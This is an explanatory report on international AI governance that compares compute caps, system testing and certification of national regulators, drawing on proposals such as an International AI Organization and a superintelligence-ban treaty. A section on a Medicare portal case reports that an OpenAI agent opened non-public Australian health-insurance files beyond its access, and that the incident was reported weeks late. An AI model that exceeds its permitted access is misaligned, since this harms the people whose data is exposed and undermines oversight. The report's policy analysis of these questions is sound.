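# International AI rules that hold states to agreed safety and oversight standards

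## What it means to regulate states rather than AI systems

Many proposals for international AI governance would regulate the technology itself, for instance by requiring every powerful model to pass a test or by limiting the size of model that anyone may build. Others would regulate states, which would agree on a minimum standard of AI oversight. Each state would write that standard into its own law and enforce it on the companies in its territory, and an international body would check whether it had done so. A state that failed the check could lose foreign markets for its AI products or access to the specialised chips needed to develop AI.

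The central obligation is a compliance-based rule, an international rule that requires a state to have and enforce domestic AI oversight that meets an agreed standard. Aviation, shipping and finance already work under rules of this kind, but no international body certifies how states oversee AI, and no treaty makes trade in AI depend on that oversight. Any claim about how such a regime would perform is therefore an inference, mostly from those other industries.

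### Three levels at which a rule can apply

A jurisdiction is the territory and people over which a state, or a body such as the EU, can make and enforce law. The domestic regulator is the national authority that supervises AI developers and data centres there. In the proposals discussed here, it would mainly oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models partly by danger, as general-purpose models capable enough to pose risks to public safety. Over time the two definitions can cover different models, because the most capable model may not be dangerous and a dangerous model stays dangerous after a newer one overtakes it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already noted this difficulty, since models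 at the frontier a year earlier were by then outdated and also widely available.

A developer creates a model in a training run, in which computers feed the model a very large body of text, images or other data and adjust its internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a size above which regulators might step in. A thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that threshold in about twelve days.

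An international AI rule can apply to a training run, a system or a state. Run-level controls include caps on the computation a training run may use, and system-level controls include tests a model or product must pass before release. Compliance-based rules apply to the state. If the worry is that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, a run-level control might forbid developers to train anything above a certain size. A system-level control might require the developer to show that the finished model gives no such help. A compliance-based rule would require the government to have a regulator with the legal power to demand that evidence, staff who can judge it, and penalties it actually uses.

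A standard for states can include rules at the other levels. It can require every government to cap training runs or test models, and the standard that Trager and colleagues sketch has states license large runs. The choice of level therefore mainly affects who answers to other countries for the controls, and less which controls exist.

Three organisations already hold states to account in this way, and the AI proposals borrow from all of them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that audits how states oversee aviation safety. It sets the standards for pilots' licences, which national authorities then issue. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a UN agency, audits how states apply shipping rules. It has no enforcement powers,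 but ports in other countries can detain or turn away the ships of a state that does not comply. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that evaluates states' controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. It examines a state's laws and whether the authorities carry them out, and it publishes "black" and "grey" lists of jurisdictions with weak controls.

### What a state owes under such a rule

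International lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. Under an obligation of result, a state must achieve a particular outcome and is in breach if it doesn't, however hard it tried. An obligation of conduct requires the state to make an effort. If a treaty said that no AI system developed in a country may cause mass casualties abroad, that would be an obligation of result, and a single disaster would put the country where the system was developed in breach. A requirement that each government supervise its developers competently would be an obligation of conduct.

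Due diligence is the standard for many obligations of conduct. Under it, a state is responsible for failing to take the steps a reasonable government would have taken to restrain private companies, but generally not for the companies' conduct itself. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice explained that this duty requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and keep administrative control over public and private operators. A year later, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an opinion on states that sponsor private companies to explore the deep seabed for minerals. It said that a sponsoring state must maintain laws and administrative measures reasonably suited to securing the company's compliance, but does not have to guarantee that compliance.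 The standard can be higher for riskier activities and can rise with new scientific knowledge.

One can only guess how a court would apply this vague duty to a company training a frontier model. A court would also normally consider the question after the harm had occurred, when one state complained about another. A compliance-based rule would turn the duty into a list of requirements and have someone check beforehand that they were met.

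Some items on the list would be small obligations of result that a state has either met or not, such as passing a law that lets its regulator halt a training run. Meeting them is technical compliance, which means having the required laws, powers and institutions. Effectiveness is harder to assess, because it depends on whether those laws and institutions achieve the intended results in practice. Trager and colleagues would have their certifying body assess both, probably by checking whether a country's regulatory system achieves a defined set of outcomes, as FATF does with eleven "immediate outcomes" for financial crime.

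Holding states to agreed standards would demand more than due diligence does. A government with a sensible law and an honest but underfunded regulator might do everything that could reasonably be expected of it and still fall short. A state could also meet the standards and break no rule even if one of its companies released an AI system that did great damage in another country.

### Why national rules may not be enough

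The case for international AI rules starts from harm that crosses borders. A company can release a model in one country and people almost everywhere can use it the same day, through an online service or, if the developer publishes the model itself, by downloading it. Trager and colleagues list possible harms such as fraud and propaganda aimed at people in any country, and chemical or biological agents designed with AI in one place and released in another. Models are files, so a thief can copy one exactly. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more people could misuse a stolen frontier model than could have built one.

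Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it. The problem may spread to more countries as training gets cheaper. Estimates cited in their footnotes suggest that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that held, matching a model that cost $100 million in computing to train would cost about $1 million four years later, and developers in a country that had only ever imported AI could build models that were recently at the frontier.

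Spillover matters more because states are under pressure to regulate less strictly than they would like. Strict rules cost money, and a developer that dislikes them can move its work, or threaten to move it, to a state with looser rules. Trager and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which states loosen their rules to give their own firms an advantage and others follow. Ho and colleagues add that the prospect of geopolitical advantage from AI gives states another motive. In 2023, opponents of regulation were already arguing that it would damage national competitiveness.

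This second argument has weaker support than the first. Models already visibly cross borders, whereas the race to the bottom is a prediction based on incentives, and both papers present it as something that may happen. Trager and colleagues also describe pressures in the other direction. Companies under strict rules have a reason to lobby for the same rules abroad, which the paper says partly explains US industry's support for the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Tailoring a product to each country's law is expensive. An accident anywhere can turn the public against the technology everywhere, as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima did for nuclear power. If these pressures were strong enough, states might settle on decent rules without anyone certifying them, but the proposals for an international body assume they are not.

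States without leading AI developers have a further reason to want common rules, because the states that have them can act alone. In June 2026 the US government cut off for two weeks all foreign nations' access to the most powerful models of Anthropic, an American AI developer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). The episode unsettled European governments, and António Costa, president of the European Council, put "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation on AI governance on the agenda of an EU summit for 13 November.

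### From a discussion forum to a certifying body

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020), the law scholar Erdélyi and the computer scientist Goldsmith proposed an intergovernmental body, tentatively named the International Artificial Intelligence Organization. This early version of the idea included no certificates or trade sanctions. Much of the paper discusses how binding the body's work should be, using a distinction drawn by the political scientists Abbott and Snidal. They call law "hard" to the extent that its rules are precise, create legal obligations, and give a third party authority to interpret and implement them, and "soft" if it is weak on any of these counts.

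Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected that strong collective oversight and enforcement would probably become indispensable eventually, because AI would shift power between states and so tempt them to cheat. But they thought no government would agree to it yet, because AI affected national security, nobody could foresee how it would develop, and states disagreed about what they wanted. The organisation they proposed would therefore start with recommendations, guidelines and non-binding standards, and could adopt binding rules later if its members wished. They cared more about speed than binding force, because they wanted to reach governments before each had passed its own diverging laws, which would be politically painful to undo.

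By July 2023, when Ho and colleagues published their paper, the focus had moved from discussion to monitoring. The paper describes four possible institutions. The relevant one, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they did. The checks range in intrusiveness. The least intrusive is self-reporting by states, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The most intrusive is international inspection of large data centres, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force fall between the two, since they monitor jurisdictions. Ho and colleagues recommended none of these outright. They wrote that such a body "may be valuable" if the risks turned out to be global and no state could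 defend itself by technical means alone, and they doubted that standard-setting could keep pace with the technology.

Trager and colleagues took the middle position a month later and built a full proposal on it; Trager, Ho and Carnegie worked on both papers. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify jurisdictions, rather than firms or AI projects, for adopting the agreed standard and being able to enforce it. Domestic regulators would supervise firms by licensing developers, large training runs and data centres, though a state with little capacity could ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf. Participating states would use trade law to refuse imports that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that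 a few major states might start the organisation, and that their trade policies would then give other states a reason to join.

Trager and colleagues rely on domestic regulators because they expect states to accept oversight more readily if their own officials carry out the inspections. International inspectors inside a frontier company would learn things that its home government does not want rivals to know.

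The 2023 proposal differs most from the 2020 one in its trade element, to which Erdélyi and Goldsmith had already raised an objection. They wrote that changes powerful states force on weaker ones are "at best symbolic and short-lived", because domestic officials and firms block their implementation. It is debatable whether the loss of a market counts as force in their sense. But a state that passes an AI law only to protect its exports has little reason to enforce it, and an auditor who read only statutes would miss the lack of enforcement.

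### Civilian AI only

The IAIO would not cover military and intelligence systems. Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private companies build most of the leading models; in 2022 US firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Second, governments were already discussing civilian regulation, so adding international rules looked achievable. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want to delay civilian rules until it succeeded.

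*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that similar exemptions for defence and national security recur in national law across the countries it covers, most clearly in the EU's AI Act. It also reports that governments often handle those fields through unpublished documents. An international auditor would have trouble examining those fields even with a mandate to do so.

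Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as the military, but they also say the distinction between civilian and military AI depends on the context in which a system is applied. A commercial model that an army buys and uses would be civilian by the first test and military by the second. Because private companies build most frontier models, such cases are unlikely to be rare, and a treaty would have to settle how to classify them.

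### The nearest existing treaty

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is the closest thing to an international duty on states to oversee AI. The treaty is meant to keep AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its members adopted the text in May 2024 after two years of negotiations with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

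The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* notes that another three months must pass after the fifth ratification, so the convention could enter into force in early 2027 at the earliest. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed.

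The convention does not yet fully bind anyone, but signing it does create a more limited duty. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose.

Once in force, the convention would require parties to adopt laws or other measures suited to the severity and likelihood of harm, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. This reads much like due diligence. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other private companies, a state has only to "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it declares how it will do so. The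 declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database differ widely. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. Since private companies build most frontier models, the treaty's loosest requirements apply to the developers that matter most to public safety.

Article 24 of the convention requires each party to report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public bodies and private companies. The Conference would interpret the text and follow its implementation, but Portfolio stresses that it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. This is at the mild end of Ho and colleagues' scale because no outside auditor assesses the state and no trade depends on the result.

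Portfolio describes the treaty with a phrase from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but has so far served mostly to signal support, which earns signatories some credit. By Abbott and Snidal's three measures, it would create real obligations but leave them imprecise and give a third party little authority over them. Governments have still been slow to ratify it. Some of the delay is ordinary parliamentary business, but Portfolio suggests that some of it is wariness of the Conference itself, which could in time build up shared expectations of what members must do. If governments are wary of a forum that has no power to punish them, they would presumably be warier of an organisation whose verdict could reduce their trade.

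## Choosing between rules for states, systems and training runs

International rules on dangerous AI could require monitoring the computers that train a system, testing the system once it exists, or checking that the government responsible for it can do both. The comparison below is inferred from the design of the proposals.

| | Rule on training runs | Rule on systems | Rule on states |
|---|---|---|---|
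| What someone must observe | Where the chips are and what they are computing | How a model behaves in tests and in use | Laws, the regulator's powers and staff, and its record of using them |
| Who observes it | Inspectors at data centres, with help from intelligence agencies | The developer, outside testers or a regulator | The domestic regulator watches developers, and international auditors watch the regulator |
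| How soon a breach shows | Within days at a monitored site, perhaps never at a hidden one | Before release if a test catches it, otherwise after something goes wrong | At the next audit, unless an accident exposes it sooner |
| Secrets at risk | Training code, training data and the location of computing sites | The model's abilities and weaknesses, and possibly the model file | Mainly the regulator's files |
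| Main cost | Permanent inspection, and the lost benefits of models that nobody may train | Repeated testing of every new model | A competent regulator in every state |
| Who can cheat most easily | A government or company with undeclared chips | A developer that holds back results or never submits a model | A government that passes a good law and doesn't use it |

The hardest choice is between regulating what inspectors can measure and regulating what people fear. Governments count the computing operations in a training run, though these are not what people fear, because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models and because the chips that perform them are expensive, hard to hide and controlled by a few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies,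 while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Regulating what a model can do would be more direct than limiting computation, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, as Belfield notes, and sometimes only after releasing it. By then a thief may have copied the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that its limit on computation is a stand-in. A better rule might require approval of a "safety case", a developer's structured argument that its system is safe, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that to be workable.

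A rule on states addresses the danger less directly than a rule on systems or training runs. The auditor reads statutes and case files and infers whether competent people are overseeing the developers. One audit can cover every model in the country, including kinds nobody had thought of when states wrote the standard. But this inference can be wrong, and the error may go unnoticed for years.

### Treaties that cap or halt large training runs

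In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so they want governments to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

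The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This cap is low by current standards, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded it. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first check the training code. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the main cap, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not recall those models, but they could try to limit how much people improved them.

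Inspectors would check these limits by tracking chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (an AI chip from the American company Nvidia) would have to be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and list all such groups, would update the list at least every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. On fairly optimistic assumptions, an unmonitored group of 16 H100s could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

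Inspectors would use cameras and power meters to monitor continuously what the chips at a declared site were doing, and could rerun some of the declared work to check the declaration. They could also restrict the cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so chips on slow connections could serve users but could not be used in a large training run. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

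Undeclared chips are harder to find. Governments would look for them through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum by other states. A state under suspicion would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, which is well above their proposed limit of 16.

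The treaty as drafted also has a political gap, because either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own territory. Such an inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which would at first consist of those two countries. If one refused, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the treaty encourages it to use.

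Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how well such checks could work against a state determined to hide a breach. They describe six largely separate kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but a state could probably get round the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them. The human sources could be ready sooner, and how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The study covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so its cautious optimism doesn't extend to a treaty that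 has to detect as few as 17 chips.

Even a perfectly enforced cap would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under it, as Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher and colleagues start from the same problem and add that some research, such as work on training a model across many scattered sites, would undermine inspections. They would therefore ban certain research too. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

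A cap also needs some way to end. Finke surveyed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with terms for ending once it has achieved its purpose. The paper recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave early with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so a member could withdraw before an outsider with a new data centre overtook it. The remaining members would also have only four months to respond.

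### An inspectorate on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It monitors more than 700 sites that countries have declared, using inspectors, cameras and seals, and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders were among those who suggested a similar body for AI. Inspectors from such a body would look for breaches by entering data centres and comparing what they found with what the operator had declared.

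Outside inspectors can be more credible than domestic regulators. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's work to that of a lift company and said that a notice about the lift from the building's owner might not be as credible. Trager and colleagues quote him to support letting the IAIO, the certifying body they propose, monitor firms for states that ask it to.

Trager and colleagues prefer certifying jurisdictions to inspecting every data centre. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement closely modelled on this would exempt the countries with the leading developers, where inspection matters most. If it included them, those countries would worry about their developers' secrets. They also consider referral to the UN Security Council too political and too slow.

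The nuclear record on undeclared activity is mixed. The IAEA began to consider information from national intelligence services only after secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq following the Gulf War. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too.

Some proposals described as nuclear-style are much closer to certifying states. In Belfield's version, an International AI Agency would monitor domestic regulation, and a separate agreement would stop countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. Companies would notify their own government before a frontier run, and auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres. Auditors could check the reports by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an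 unannounced run, and the check would not show the auditor what it was computing. The plan includes international inspection of data centres only as a trial in its last stage.

Belfield admits that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms made enormous data centres unnecessary. Any rule that depends on counting computation has the same weakness.

### Keeping a threshold current

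Governments might ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP because models trained with that much computation are dangerous, but researchers could then find ways to train equally capable models with less. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ ÷ *g*ᵗ FLOP would be enough to match them after *t* years. Scher and colleagues take *g* to be 3, close to the tenfold fall in cost every two years that Ho and colleagues cited. Progress could be faster, so the table also includes times for *g* = 6. All the times are for the largest group of chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

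| Years after the ban | Equivalent run at 3 times a year | Time on 16 H100s | Equivalent run at 6 times a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |

After three years at the slower rate, someone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could match the banned run in under a month. At the faster rate, the equivalent run would by then take less than 10²² FLOP, the treaty's reporting threshold, so nobody would have to report it. At the slower rate, it would fall below that threshold after about 4.2 years.

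Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is nearly two years of progress at the slower rate, and the next jump might come with little warning.

Lowering the cap could offset gains in efficiency. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But a lower cap needs closer monitoring. To give the same assurance, the 16-chip limit would have to fall with the cap, and after three years at the slower rate of efficiency improvement it would be about 0.6 of one H100. Governments would then have to register individual chips, and eventually home computers. The proposed research ban is meant to prevent this by slowing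 efficiency gains, so that each threshold lasts longer.

In Belfield's account, several governments had settled on roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for giving a model extra scrutiny. The threshold would rise over time so that it affected only a few frontier runs. That makes sense if the newest models carry most of the risk. But if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as giving competent help with a biological weapon, a rising threshold would exempt more and more models that have it.

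A compliance-based rule could set no threshold itself and require each state to keep its own up to date. Trager and colleagues expect the threshold in their sketch to need adjusting as algorithms improve. They point out that regulators could estimate the improvement from the computation each model used and its scores on standard tests, without seeing anyone's algorithms. A state could then respond to a sudden improvement without waiting for others to amend a treaty.

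It is harder to tell whether a state has broken a duty to keep its thresholds up to date than whether a training run has exceeded a fixed cap. If one regulator assumed that efficiency triples each year and another that it grows sixfold, their thresholds would differ by a factor of eight after three years, and both could defend their figures. A government that wanted to spare its industry could choose the lower estimate and document its reasons carefully. An auditor who thought the resulting threshold was out of date would have to persuade others that the estimate was too low. Finke finds a similar tension in deciding when to relax a cap, because the conditions that best track the real risk tend to be the hardest to verify.

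As a compromise, an international body could publish a threshold every year and give states a few months to adopt it. Auditors would then mostly check whether states had adopted it on time. Disputes over the threshold would move to the body that sets it, and governments might keep the best evidence to themselves. Trager and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a tenfold gain in efficiency from an international regulator so that rivals don't learn of it. The published threshold would then be ten times too high for that state's developers. Trager and colleagues suggest this may matter less while the technique remains in one country, because the regulator there can act on it. This depends on that regulator being willing to act.

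### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that can take actions with little supervision, such as browsing websites or running programs. OpenAI reported the incident to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened.

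A rule on training runs would have applied well before June. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the cap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. That treaty would have barred OpenAI from training a new model of that size and required the US government to stop it from trying. But if the agent ran on a model from before the treaty, OpenAI could have kept using it, and the caps do not limit which files an agent may open. Under a milder rule, OpenAI would only have had to notify the US government before a frontier run, so Washington would have known that a large model was coming without Australia being told.

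A system-level rule would have applied to OpenAI directly. Before releasing the agent, the company might have had to show that the agent stays within the access its user has given it. Testing for this could have caught the problem, although a test environment is never quite like a real government portal. A rule that applies only at release would not cover an agent that the company was still training or using internally. The company might also have had to tell the affected government about the incident within, say, 72 hours of discovering it. Australia could pass a law like that on its own, but might struggle to enforce it against a company whose staff and records are mostly in another country.

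A compliance-based rule would have applied to the US government. Before June, the government would have needed a regulator with the power to set reporting deadlines and to make companies keep logs that reveal this kind of access. Once OpenAI reported the incident, the regulator would have had to investigate and, if the standard required it, inform Australia. The agent's behaviour would not have put the United States in breach, and perhaps one late report would not have either. An auditor who visited in 2027 would ask when the regulator found out and what it did next. The United States would fall short on technical compliance if the regulator had no power to demand a report, and on effectiveness if it had the power but ignored the delay.

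In June 2026, the 72-hour deadline would have helped Australia more than an audit finding in 2027. The compliance-based rule would have helped earlier, by obliging the United States to set a deadline at all. Its wording would matter a great deal, because if OpenAI noticed the access only in September, it could have met a deadline that runs from discovery without reporting any earlier than it did. The standard would also have to make regulators check that companies are looking for such incidents.

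### When the state breaks the rule

A compliance-based rule relies on the government to supervise developers, report on itself and supply much of the auditor's evidence. If a government trained dangerous models in secret, it would be both regulator and offender. The training might not even count as a breach under the IAIO proposal, which leaves out military and intelligence systems.

Trager and colleagues justified that exemption partly by noting that private companies led the field, "at least for now". Governments may change that. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project, because soon only the richest companies and states will be able to afford them. If they did, governments would help run the project that produced the world's most capable models. Its members could argue that it fell outside the civilian rules,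 which would then apply to every developer except the leading one.

Rules on training runs look stronger for government and military AI, since a chip counts towards the limit whoever owns it. Rules on systems are little help, because a government that builds a model for its own use never has to submit it for release. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes military data centres but would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive ones. They name secret state-backed projects and countries that stay outside the treaty among the main threats to it, and they admit that states may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military facilities. Ho and colleagues also expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they thought the major powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced AI.

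A treaty on training runs adds monitoring of the chip supply. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. If inspectors counted chips as they left the factory and again as they arrived at declared sites, the two counts would not match if a government had diverted some. This would work less well for chips already sold, and China's growing domestic chip industry could weaken it further.

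States can combine these levels, because a compliance-based standard can include controls on individual training runs. The licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues sketch includes such controls, and would also forbid data centres with more than about 1,000 chips from selling computing power to unlicensed developers. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also works partly through states. Each government would have to stop private companies from exceeding its caps and set up an agency to penalise banned research. The two proposals differ more in who checks the chips and what developers may do with them than in whether states have duties.

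In a combined regime, auditors would have a definite number to check, and a domestic regulator could watch companies between audits. The regime would still not expose a government that exempted its own data centres. To cover those, the standard could require each state to declare how many AI chips it owns, perhaps without revealing what they are for. Other states would have to use their own intelligence services to search for undeclared chips, and a powerful state might escape any penalty even if they found some.

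Scher and colleagues' deeper objection to licensing is that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. If they are right, an honest and well-audited regulator could follow every procedure and still approve a disastrous training run, and only a ban would be enough. But a ban would give up a great deal for little benefit if competent regulators can manage the risks. Scher and colleagues accept that their ban would sacrifice useful AI and impose costs on industry. Combining the levels cannot resolve this disagreement, because a compliance-based standard could require states either to license large runs or to forbid them.

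The choice of level depends largely on how far states trust one another. Allies might accept assurances from each other's regulators after an independent audit. For anything they thought decisive, the United States and China would probably want inspectors or instruments next to the chips instead. Both routes could start modestly. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building, and Belfield with domestic rules that an international agency later monitors. In either case, a government would first need a regulator with the power to find out who is training which models.

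## What the standard would require of a state

A standard for states would start with legislation that gives a regulator its powers, because a government needs a regulator to know who is training which AI models. Nobody has drafted a complete standard. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing scheme, and they say that their proposed certifying body, the IAIO, could work with many other approaches. Most of the remaining elements already appear in laws that governments have passed since 2023.

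### The elements of a standard

The legislation would have to define which developers and models it covers and what they must do, and either create a regulator or give the job to an existing agency. Trager and colleagues expect one central agency to work better than several that each oversee one use of AI, partly because legislatures would otherwise have to write separate rules for every use. The agency would need the power to demand documents, enter premises and question staff, and enough money to hire people who could otherwise work for the developers. Negotiators can write those powers into a standard almost word for word, but they would find it harder to specify competence, and no minimum number of staff would suit both the United States and a country with a single data centre as its entire AI industry.

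The regulator also has to learn about projects early enough to act. A registration scheme requires developers to tell the regulator who they are and what they are building, while a licensing scheme makes them wait for the regulator's permission. Registration is much cheaper to run, but the regulator then needs some other legal power to intervene if it objects to a project.

Security rules would require developers to protect their models from theft, especially the weights, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The regulator's computers would also need protection, since its files may describe developers' security measures. For this reason, Trager and colleagues suggest that a country with weak cybersecurity might hand its monitoring to the IAIO.

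An incident-reporting rule needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and somebody to report to. The Medicare portal case suggests adding a duty to look for incidents. An international standard would also have to specify when a regulator must warn other governments, which a purely national law can leave out.

The power to stop a developer can mean that a regulator may order a company to halt a training run or withdraw a model. It can also mean that the law requires the company to build in a kill switch, a way to shut down its models and all copies of them. California's legislature included a kill switch requirement in S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by a Washington think tank, found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

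Even a government with no AI law may be able to stop a developer. According to CSIS, the US government used an export-control directive to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. An auditor who read only American AI law would miss this power. But export controls are a poor substitute for a regulator's order, because they restrict what foreigners can get and would not obviously let the government halt a dangerous training run in the US.

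Trager and colleagues want liability, which applies after harm occurs, to accompany licensing and deter developers from taking risks. They point out that people harmed by AI in the United States may struggle even to show a court that they have the right to sue. They propose new statutes or rules with penalties for developers that break standards on responsible development and release. A standard for states would have to specify whether foreigners can also claim. If they can't, liability would do little about harm that crosses borders, which is the main reason for having international rules.

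### The three licences in the 2023 proposal

Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could require every state to license models, firms and data centres. They give example figures for two of the three.

A model would need a licence if developing it took more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Before building it, the firm would send its domestic regulator a "model card", a summary of the training procedure and the data, together with details of the computing hardware. The firm or an outside party would then assess the risks the model could pose to society. The regulator would have the technical means to check that the project ran on the hardware the firm had named. After release, the regulator would control access to the model. For example, developers would have to prevent customers from retraining it for forbidden purposes and stop anyone from copying its weights or code.

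Firms that train models using more than a set amount of computation would need their own licence. To get it, a firm would have to show that its systems are secure, follow guidance on sharing models, and document that it obeyed the rules on earlier projects. A firm that hid one training run could then lose permission for all later ones.

Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third kind of licence. The operator would have to refuse unlicensed customers, account for every such chip it bought from manufacturers, defend its systems against attack, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. An operator that failed to do this would face penalties and might lose its licence. The reports on customers would give the regulator a second source of information about developers. This check would be weaker where the developer owns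 the data centre, because the information from both sources would then come from the same company.

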